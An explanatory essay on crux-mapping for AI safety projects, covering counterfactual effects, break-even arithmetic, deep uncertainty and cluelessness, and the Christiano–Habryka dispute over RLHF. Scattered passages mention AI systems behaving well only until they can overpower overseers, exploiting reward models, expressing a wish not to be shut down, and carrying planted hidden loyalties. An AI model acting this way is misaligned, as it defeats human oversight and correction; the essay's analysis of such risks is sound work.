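# Crux-mapping: finding the beliefs that decide whether an AI safety project helps or harms

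## What it means for a safety project to help or harm

Crux-mapping is the attempt to find the beliefs that a disagreement depends on. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, often share that aim and have read many of the same papers, but still disagree about whether a given project makes a catastrophe more or less likely. A project can be anything that someone might fund, join or campaign for, such as a line of research, a law, or a company's decision to publish a model.

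Richard Ngo's 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* uses biological weapons to show how such a split can arise. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) The example concerns open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that anyone can download, run and retrain the model. If terrorists are the people most likely to build a biological weapon, open release looks bad because it gives them a capable assistant they would otherwise lack. If the main threat is instead states, which Ngo thinks are probably behind most of the worst biological weapons, open release may look good. A state will have advanced AI and use it for attack whether or not anyone publishes a model, but publishing one helps the people working on defences. Ngo said that conclusions "might totally flip", even though the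 model and the manner of its release are the same in both cases.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies backed open-weights AI in a public letter in the summer of 2026. Critics fear that criminals will use such models for hacking or for advice on weapons, and that anyone can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Supporters apply Ngo's argument about states to criminals, answering that bad actors will get capable models regardless and that everyone else needs them for protection.

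### Compared with what?

Both camps are comparing a world in which the release happens with a world in which it does not. The difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it is the project's counterfactual effect:

counterfactual effect = expected outcome with the project − expected outcome without it

The project's sign is positive if this difference is above zero and negative if it is below. A verdict is one person's judgement of the sign, such as "open release does more harm than good".

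A project's sign depends on its expected effect, so it can be negative even if things will probably turn out well. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% without a project and 11% with it, the project would do harm in expectation, even though there would still be an 89% chance of avoiding one. Likewise, a good project may be followed by a disaster that it made less likely.

People often get the comparison wrong by looking only at what a project does directly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. Suppose ten companies have similarly capable models, and three of them make theft of their weights impossible. This has almost no counterfactual effect, since a state that cannot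 steal from those three will steal from one of the other seven. Protection against sabotage, however, is useful even if only some companies have it. If an attacker has planted hidden loyalties in seven companies' models, the three clean ones are very valuable, and each further company that protects itself adds to the benefit.

The same reasoning applies to the argument about Anthropic. Critics say that by competing at the frontier, the company encourages a race towards AGI. Karnofsky replied that most of the other players want to race anyway. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow slightly and the world would be worse off on balance. His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in it. The bigger problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had withdrawn, so both his verdict and the critics'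 depend on forecasts of what its rivals would do.

Astral Codex Ten applies the test to another project, a campaign to ban open weights before they cause a disaster. The blog's author expects governments to impose a ban after the first serious incident anyway, so a campaign now would use up goodwill and gain little, even if the critics are right about the danger. The author does not apply this reasoning to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would try to give no warning. Open release and the campaign against it are separate projects with separate baselines, so a person can think open release is risky and still judge the campaign negatively.

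### How a safety measure can do harm

A project that aims at safety can still do harm. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne give a deliberately simple example in *AI Safety* (2024). A climber is going to fall sooner or later. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher before falling, and a fall from high up is deadly. Giving her the chalk is therefore irresponsible. In the AI version, a system is steadily becoming more powerful, a failure does more damage the more powerful the system is, and a safety measure delays the first failure until the system is more powerful. Under these assumptions, the measure has a lower expected value than doing nothing.

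The argument is valid, but it depends on every one of those assumptions, especially that the failure will happen whatever anyone does. If the measure has a fair chance of preventing the failure permanently, or if people use the delay to make the system sturdier, the conclusion no longer follows. The case shows that a safety measure can be harmful, but not how often real ones are.

Few people who have estimated the odds that AI safety work helps sound confident. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the odds of a person's work in AI safety being good rather than bad over the whole long-run future are worse than 51 to 49. He said even research on detecting deceptive AI could backfire, for instance by giving people a false sense of security. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60 to 40 was reasonable for some kinds of work over the next 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky broadly accepted that a shorter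 horizon allows more confidence. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Elias Schmied (2026) tentatively put the chance that AI safety work has been good on balance so far at maybe 60%. These are personal guesses by people who favour the work, and none is based on measurement.

Safety work as a whole can also be more likely to help than any one project. Wiblin objected that doubling all the safety work in the world must surely be better than a coin toss. Karnofsky agreed, reasoning that noise shrinks as the sample grows. If 10,000 projects are independent and equal in size, and each has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, their total effect will be positive about 98% of the time. With 100 such projects, the chance is only a little better than even. But real projects are not independent, and if many of them share a mistaken assumption, adding more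 of them won't cancel out the resulting error.

### Threat models, cruxes and considerations

The two halves of Ngo's example differed in their threat model, which is an account of who or what would cause an AI catastrophe and by what steps. "A terrorist group uses a published model's advice to make and spread a pathogen" is a threat model. The term comes from computer security, where it usually presupposes an attacker. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it that way for the misuse of AI. In that approach, analysts describe the possible attackers and their motives, work out what a model would enable each of them to do, and trace the most plausible routes to harm and the likely damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead uses the phrase "risk pathway modeling", because some dangers from AI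 involve no clear attacker. This report uses "threat model" in the wider sense that includes those dangers, because whether a project helps or harms can depend as much on an AI system escaping control, or on a slow catastrophe that nobody intended, as on a terrorist.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak sorts such accounts into families in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). They include deliberate misuse, loss of control over AI, a seizure of power by a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures add up. Barak lists them because a measure against one may make another more likely. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few trusted people makes sense if one fears misuse but looks dangerous if one fears that those people will seize power.

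Barak's views also depend on the threat. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to favour defenders eventually, so wants at least as much effort to go into equipping them as into blocking attackers. On biological weapons, Barak is less sure which side AI favours, and treats limits on what models will answer as a way to gain time to build other defences.

A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would change that person's verdict. *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien's chapter in the Center for Applied Rationality's handbook, uses school dress codes as an example. Suppose someone supports dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and soften differences of wealth between pupils. Good evidence that the codes do neither might well end that person's support. If it doesn't, the person has learned that their support rested on a further reason they hadn't stated. People can be wrong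 about their own cruxes, and sometimes the only way to find out is to give up the belief and see whether the verdict changes.

A consideration is a reason that shifts a judgement but isn't enough to reverse it alone. If the supporter of dress codes would keep the view after giving up the point about distraction, because the point about wealth is enough, then distraction was a consideration. The same belief can be a crux for one person and a consideration for another. Someone who opposes open release mainly for fear of terrorists might change sides if convinced that states are the real danger. Another opponent, who objects because nobody can take back a published model, may find that mildly reassuring and remain opposed. How far a belief has to move to reverse the judgement depends on its break-even point, the value at which the project's expected effect is zero.

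A crux can also be about the counterfactual rather than the threat. Ngo's case for open release, for example, fails without the claim that states will have the AI anyway.

### Disagreeing about risk, about ranking and about sign

People arguing about AI safety conflate three questions: how large the danger is, which project would do the most good, and whether a particular project does net harm. They can agree on one and disagree on another. Two people may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% but disagree about whether openly releasing AI models helps or harms, because one is worried about terrorists and the other about governments. Two others may put the chance at 1% and 50% but agree that better screening of DNA orders would help.

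Disputes about which project is better are milder than disputes about whether a project helps or harms, because someone who ranks two good projects wrongly still backs a good one. Karnofsky contrasted AI with global health, where almost everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable disease. In AI, he said, whatever a person is trying to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to ask how promising a line of research is and, separately, whether it might cause harm. Yet a project can do harm just by displacing a better one. If a fashionable project draws people away from an approach that would have worked, its counterfactual effect is negative, because people would have pursued the better approach without it.

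Crux-mapping a project concerns its sign, meaning whether it helps or harms. Most research on disagreement concerns the size or nature of the risk instead. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and found that 82% of 9,182 pairs were contradictory. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causation, and rarely about present facts. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise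 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger over the next century. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* covers researchers' views on the relative promise of different technical directions. Findings about risk or relative promise do not establish whether a project helps or harms without further argument.

In one survey, people who disagreed sharply about AI risk did not disagree in the same way about safety work. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. On whether safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", safety researchers averaged 2.14 and industry staff 1.86, so the less worried group was, if anything,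 slightly more favorable to safety work. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and the statement concerns wasted effort in the field at large, not whether a particular project raises the danger.

Researchers have three main techniques for finding which beliefs decide a verdict. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a crux they share, meaning a belief that they also disagree about and that would lead either of them to switch sides if they changed their mind about it. An argument map is a diagram showing which claims support or attack which others, and it helps people see which premises a verdict rests on and where two lines of reasoning diverge. In adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together to produce evidence both sides would accept. As the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania describes it, they agree in advance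 that the test is fair and could change their minds.

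## How a single belief can reverse the verdict on a project

Whichever technique people use, they are looking for a belief that could reverse a verdict. Whether a belief can do that depends on how much is at stake on each side as well as how confident the person is.

Take a project that does good under one threat model, A, and harm under another, B, and suppose for now that exactly one of the two is right. If A is right, the project brings a benefit b. If B is right, it does harm h. Both figures measure counterfactual effects. A person whose credence in A (the probability they give it) is p has a credence of 1 − p in B, so for that person:

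expected value = pb − (1 − p)h

The project breaks even when the two terms are equal. Setting pb = (1 − p)h and solving for p gives the break-even point:

p* = h / (b + h)

Someone should judge the project good on balance if their credence in A is above the break-even point p*, and bad if it is below. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, p* is one half. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, a supporter needs to be more than 90% confident in A.

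### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the project is the open release of a model, as in Ngo's talk. Let A be the claim that states are the main source of biological weapons, and B the claim that terrorists are. If b = 2 and h = 1, then p* = 1/3.

Ana's credence in A is 0.5, so she values the release at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 and supports it. Ben's credence is 0.2, so he values it at 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 and opposes it. If either adopted the other's credence, they would change sides, so the probability of A is a crux for both of them.

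Carla's credence in p is 0.9, and she values the release at +1.7. Her credence is further from Ana's than Ben's is, but she and Ana both support the release, so their disagreement about terrorists and states doesn't affect what they would do. Carla's verdict could reverse too, but only if she learned something that lowered her credence from 0.9 to below one third, whereas Ana's credence would only have to fall from 0.5.

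The example assumes that one of the two threat models is right. If both could be wrong, and the release would make no difference in that case, the verdict depends on how likely A is relative to B. With these stakes, the release is good on balance if A is more than half as likely as B, however unlikely both are.

People can also agree on p and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose Ana and Dev both put p at 0.5 and b at 2, but Ana thinks the harm under B would be 1 and Dev thinks it would be 3. Ana gets +0.5 and Dev gets −0.5. Their crux is the size of the harm, specifically whether it would be larger than 2. Ana's break-even point is 1/3 and Dev's is 0.6, so more evidence about who builds biological weapons would bring them to agree only if it was strong enough to move p below 1/3, where both would oppose the release, or above 0.6, where both would support it.

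### Verdicts that rest on several beliefs

Some verdicts have no single crux. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four separate reasons favour a project, each worth +1, and that its downsides are worth −2.5. The total is +1.5. It falls to +0.5 if a supporter gives up any one reason, and to −0.5 if she gives up two, which reverses the verdict. Each reason alone is therefore only a consideration, and the argument that cruxes are rare rests on cases like this. A supporter who concedes one reason and keeps her verdict has added correctly, though the opponent who refuted it may think she is being stubborn. After that first concession, each of the three remaining reasons is a crux.

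Testing one belief at a time can therefore make a verdict look more robust than it is. In the release example, lowering Ana's credence from 0.5 to 0.4 gives +0.2, and raising her estimate of the harm from 1 to 1.8 gives +0.1, but making both changes gives −0.28. Someone who becomes more worried about terrorists may well make both, because the same news can suggest that terrorists are more likely to try and that they would do more damage.

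Correlation between beliefs can also hide a crux. Suppose the supporter with four reasons gives each a 90% chance of being sound, so the project's expected value is 3.6 − 2.5 = +1.1. If the reasons are independent and she learns that one is unsound, the expected value falls to 2.7 − 2.5 = +0.2 and she still supports the project. But all four might depend on one assumption, such as that governments will enforce the rules they pass. If that assumption is false, she loses all four reasons and the project is worth −2.5. The assumption is a crux even though it was not on her list, so looking for what several reasons have in common can be more useful than attacking them one by one.

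### What an answer is worth

The same arithmetic helps people decide which questions to investigate. The decision value of information is how much a person's expected outcome improves if they get an answer before choosing. Suppose that not releasing the model is worth zero, and that Ana could learn for certain which threat model is right. Without the answer, she would release and expect +0.5. With it, she would release only if A is right, so she would have a 0.5 chance of gaining 2 and no risk of harm, for an expected value of +1. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 to her. It is worth only 0.1 to Carla, who would expect 1.8 with it and 1.7 without it.

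| Credence in A | Expected value of the release | Verdict | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | negative | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0 | breaks even | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | positive | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1.7 | positive | 0.1 |

Investigating the belief is most valuable at the break-even point, where a person is most likely to make a wrong choice that matters.

Real studies are less reliable than this. Suppose a study identifies the right threat model 80% of the time. If it points to B, Ana's credence falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and she drops the release, so the study has a decision value of 0.2 for her. The same result would take Carla from 0.9 to about 0.69, a large change, but she would still release, so the study has no decision value for her. The Forecasting Research Institute's belief VOI measures the expected movement in one person's forecast, and its VOD measures the expected change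 in the gap between two people's forecasts. Unlike decision value, neither depends on the break-even point. An answer also has to be worth the resources it takes to get and any delay while people wait for it.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

All of this assumes that people can put numbers on their beliefs. Often decision makers cannot agree on how likely future events are, or even on how actions lead to consequences. Researchers at the RAND Corporation call this deep uncertainty and have developed a method for it called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts start with a plan rather than a forecast. They use a computer model to work out how the plan would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results statistically for what distinguishes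 the cases in which it fails. Decision makers can then change the plan and repeat the test, or judge whether protection against those failures is worth the cost.

One of their cases has the same structure as the project with four reasons. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, drew up a long-range plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan under 200 sets of assumptions, and it failed in about 120, where failure meant a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The analysts varied six uncertain factors and traced the failures to a combination of three: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in the share of it reaching the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more severely than the agency expected. Unless all three occurred, the plan should do reasonably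 well. An analyst who varied one factor at a time could have missed the combination.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress passed a law committing the government to cover part of very large losses. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, a central question was whether renewing it would save taxpayers money or cost them money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the answer depended mostly on two: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and had concluded that renewal would be costly. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption would have led them to the opposite conclusion. The crux was a belief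 about what Congress would do after an attack if the law had lapsed. Congress did renew the law, but the analysis may not have been the reason.

Isaak Mengesha and coauthors began applying the method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They built scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they looked for scenarios covering every combination of three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario and ranked them under several decision rules. One rule ranked highest the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without backfiring, and another was based only on the worst cases.

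Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. It ranked containing a deployed AI system first and mobilising institutions almost last. If the general pattern holds, governments that disagree about strategy could still agree on much of what to build first. But Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and they treat the ranking as an illustration. The ranking also covers only which capabilities to prioritise, not whether building them would help or harm.

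Robust decision making identifies the conditions under which a plan fails, but people still have to judge how likely those conditions are. It also tests only the assumptions that somebody thought to include in the model.

### When the reasons cannot be weighed

Some uncertainty about consequences is harmless. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the day of everyone the two of them meet afterwards, which changes who conceives which child, and so who is alive centuries later. One of them might be a murderous dictator. These effects will probably matter far more than the help itself, and there is no reason to expect them to actually cancel out. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves argues that we should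 therefore give both stories equal credence, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in the expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it is a problem.

Complex cluelessness is different. It arises in a choice between two actions when three conditions hold:

- there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first action would tend to be substantially better;
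- there are some reasons to think the same of the second;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which save children's lives at a cost that researchers can estimate fairly well. Saving children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These effects could be larger than the direct benefit. Unlike the stories about the dictator, the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they balance. Work on AI safety can meet the same three conditions. Research on detecting deceptive AI might prevent a disaster or, as Karnofsky said, give people a false sense of security, and there is no standard way to weigh one against the other.

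A sceptic would reply that people should settle on their best guess for every probability and calculate as usual. Greaves allows that this may be right, but she explores an alternative in which a rational person facing such evidence has an imprecise credence, meaning that a set of probability functions represents their beliefs rather than a single one. In the release example, such a person might say only that p is between 0.2 and 0.5. The expected value then ranges from −0.4 to +0.5, with the break-even point at p = 1/3.

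Greaves compares three decision rules, which give different verdicts. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every function in the set, so both releasing and not releasing are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better according to any of the functions, so neither releasing nor not releasing is permissible. On the third rule, it is indeterminate which option is permissible. She finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

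In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) defends a version of the liberal rule as plausible. Under this "maximality rule", a person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it the higher expected value. If the interval straddles p*, the person therefore prefers neither option, but does not regard them as equally good either. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer giving to the mosquito-net charity over giving to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children.

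Imprecision does not always prevent a verdict. If p is between 0.4 and 0.9, the whole interval is above 1/3, so the release is good on balance. But if the harm could also be anything from 1 to 3, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1/3 to 0.6, and the verdict is again uncertain.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the problem goes deeper, because people cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, a condition DiGiovanni calls unawareness. A person can't assign a probability to a possibility that has never occurred to them, and their intuitions may not account for such possibilities precisely enough to be trusted. DiGiovanni therefore represents the expected value of a strategy as an interval, and argues that these intervals are too wide for anyone to rank one strategy above another. The conclusion applies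 to impartial altruists, who try to weigh all the consequences of an action for everyone, however distant. It doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as a duty to be honest.

### Replies

Greaves raised a doubt about her own account. Her three conditions also hold when a government decides whether to go to war, and when a person chooses a degree course or decides whether to have children. Most people in these situations use their judgement and act, and she thinks it would be a problem to be paralysed every time. So either people exaggerate their cluelessness about charity, or the three conditions do not explain it.

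Gregory Lewis (2023) makes the fullest case for keeping precise numbers in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. One of Lewis's objections to imprecise credences is that evidence may never narrow them. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and a person's credence that it lands heads covers everything between 0 and 1, represented by a set of probability functions. However many times they flip it, for any value in that range, some function in the original set would have updated to that value, so the interval stays just as wide. Similarly, several studies and a systematic review could all find that saving children's lives increases population growth, and a few functions that barely respond to this evidence would still be enough to block a verdict.

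Lewis also cites forecasters' track records. In December 2017, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, despite knowing almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved. None did. Across many such questions, Lewis averaged a Brier score of about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster. (The Brier score measures error, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.) Someone who declined to give a number would have turned down bets that were worth taking. Lewis infers that rough guesses about long-run consequences are probably better than nothing too.

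That inference is the weakest part of the reply. As Lewis acknowledges, no question about the very long run has ever been resolved, so nobody has a track record on them. The forecasting evidence is good support for putting numbers on whether a law will pass or a company will publish its next model, but much weaker support for putting numbers on whether a larger population, or a slower arrival of advanced AI, would be good for the next thousand years.

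Other critics accept imprecise credences but reject the maximality rule. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding objects that under this rule a small change in credences can change the verdict abruptly. In the release example, if a person's credence in A has an upper bound of 0.9, raising the lower bound from 0.33 to 0.34 takes them from no verdict to a firm one, although nobody could justify choosing one lower bound over the other. Vinding prefers graded verdicts, based for instance on the midpoint of the expected values, which here would only move from 0.845 to 0.86.

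Vinding's essay shared second place in an August 2026 contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to Will Aldred's *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (2026), the first-prize essay was about randomising between options. Suppose a second project would bring a benefit of 2 if B is right and do harm of 1 if A is right, the reverse of the release. Someone whose credence in A runs from 0.2 to 0.9 has no verdict on either project alone. But if they toss a fair coin to choose between them, the expected value is +0.5 whatever the probability of A, while doing nothing is worth 0. So even a clueless person has a reason to toss the coin rather than do nothing. Splitting a budget between the two projects would have the same effect, provided that half the money buys half the result.

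One judge found the argument neat but was reluctant to give an option much weight merely because it is best according to one function in the set. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best according to one function but terrible according to another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

Another proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. Another judge doubted that the best-motivated versions would give much guidance. The contest drew 76 essays, and Aldred reports that they did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so this is better evidence of how committed they are than of whether the argument is sound.

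### What crux-mapping can still do

Crux-mapping can show whether two people disagree about the world or about how to decide, even when the evidence is this poor. Suppose Ana now puts p at exactly 0.4 and supports the release, while Ben puts it between 0.2 and 0.5 and suspends judgement. Her number lies inside his interval, so they may read the evidence about states and terrorists similarly. Their crux is whether a person with weak evidence should act on a best guess, so they would do better to discuss Lewis and Mogensen than biological weapons.

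It can also show which part of a person's uncertainty prevents a verdict. Evidence that lowered the top of Ben's interval from 0.5 to 0.4 would make him more certain about p but no closer to a verdict. He needs evidence that rules out every value below 1/3, or every value above it. Lewis similarly advises people who use precise credences to spend time on the fragile ones (those that more thought might change) that matter most to the decision, even if they are harder to investigate than the direct effects. If each new consideration reversed the last, apparently without end, Lewis would give up on the question and treat it like simple cluelessness.

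People can also narrow the question, as Wiblin did by looking only 20 to 50 years ahead. This may give a clear answer for those years, but the project's overall sign could be different.

Finally, the people running a project can sometimes change it so that the disputed belief no longer matters. The water agency did not have to settle how the climate would change, because it could adopt an adaptive plan, checking supply against demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. This alone cut failures from about 120 in 200 to about 30, and some additional recycling and storage cut them to 25. In the release example, suppose the developer gave the model only to vetted defenders, halving the benefit to 1 but reducing the harm to 0.2. The break-even point would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. Ben's whole interval would then lie above it, so he could support the project without learning anything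 new about states or terrorists.

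## The dispute over research on training with human feedback

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He meant the work to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, which it released at the end of November 2022. Some other people who care about alignment thought Christiano's work had done more harm than good, because it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT's release.

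The most detailed reply about that downside came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place. The exchange is useful because the two of them put numbers on much of what they disagreed about. But it was an ordinary comment thread rather than a formal double crux. Nobody asked either of them to name a belief that would change his verdict, and neither changed sides.

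### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. At that stage it continues whatever text it is given, which is often not what a user wants. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers instead. In the standard method, as described in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), people rank pairs of the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The method is hard to get right, and a language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

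### Christiano's case

Christiano thought the simplest plausible plan for alignment was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to evaluate what a model does and train it on those evaluations. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people are bad at judging consequences and an AI might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But he thought researchers would struggle to fix these problems until someone had a basic version working. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. He thought RLHF would show that it could be done, supply parts for more ambitious methods, and let people study real failures instead of arguing about hypothetical ones.

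He answered the objection about speed in three ways. RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, since imitation worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, somebody else was more certain to develop it. Holding it back would also create an overhang, in which companies would underestimate their models for a while and then catch up quickly, so progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

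Another objection, unrelated to speed, was that RLHF hides a model's problems without curing them. Christiano replied that companies would find other superficial fixes if they didn't have RLHF, and that researchers could still train models without it. A further objection was that RLHF is less safe than imitation. He agreed that a model copying human demonstrators won't deliberately do what they wouldn't, whereas a model trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. But he suspected that the difference in danger between equally useful models was small, and said experiments were needed to check.

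The evidence commenters offered on this point was weak. One cited the oddly uniform answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, but another pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model with supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. Some also cited an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down, but a commenter who knew the paper said that large models without RLHF behaved similarly.

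### Would supervised training have done as well?

Habryka was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered little to profits. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, and that this had been the main crux of those conversations. He recalled, though he said he might be wrong, that Christiano had reasoned that if RLHF were so commercially valuable, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it.

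Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed and called this "the likely crux". He argued that good dialogues would be hard to produce and that RLHF gave finer control over what a chatbot said, including the kind of controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

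The best available comparison was between text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests showing a real but modest improvement. One commenter who used the models most days said the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in dialogue but thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

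Even a careful test of these two models would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI may have changed other things between them. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 partly by having it imitate its own outputs that people rated highest. Some researchers count this as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and if it is one, text-davinci-002 can't represent a world without RLHF. Habryka's comparison had a similar flaw, because ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3.

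There had been earlier signs that RLHF was commercially useful. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note written soon after OpenAI published its InstructGPT models, said that people interested purely in capabilities should pay attention, since a model with 1.3 billion parameters had matched one with 175 billion. That counts against taking the small number of companies pursuing RLHF as evidence that it had little commercial value. But the result didn't show that reinforcement learning itself was responsible, and the note called for researchers to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the human preference data.

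### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done RLHF "or something else equally good". Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He thought a team at another company with no ties to Christiano's circle would be better evidence, but he knew of none. Anthropic had a team, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

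Habryka also thought the defenders of RLHF were inconsistent. They told him that others would have done the work anyway, but also that their own contribution mattered because the work might not have happened without them. Anyone who uses the first claim to discount the harm and the second to count the benefit in full will conclude that almost any project does more good than harm.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims. He said that doing something sooner or differently matters even if others would have done it eventually, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also said that a harmful side effect doesn't by itself make a project harmful overall, because it has to be weighed against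 the benefits.

He was right about the logic. Suppose that without his team, others would have developed RLHF three years later. The counterfactual effect of the work is whatever happens because people have RLHF during those three years. Even though the work was entirely replaceable, it does good if safety researchers learn a great deal in that time and companies earn little from RLHF, and harm if companies gain and researchers learn little. Replaceability makes the effect smaller, but the effect is zero only if others would have developed RLHF just as soon or if the gains and losses cancel.

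This is also how Christiano could answer the charge of inconsistency. His team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, so the benefit could come early, and by the time companies wanted it, others would have been ready to supply it. But he conceded that most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, and seemed to start working only on later ones. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. If this argument is correct, the early start was worth less than he had hoped, though that alone wouldn't make the work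 harmful.

### Ten billion dollars of what?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano thought the estimate was far too high. He doubted that the reception of ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, let alone investment in the company. Habryka replied that he had never claimed this and that he meant investment in AI everywhere, including money that Google moved around internally.

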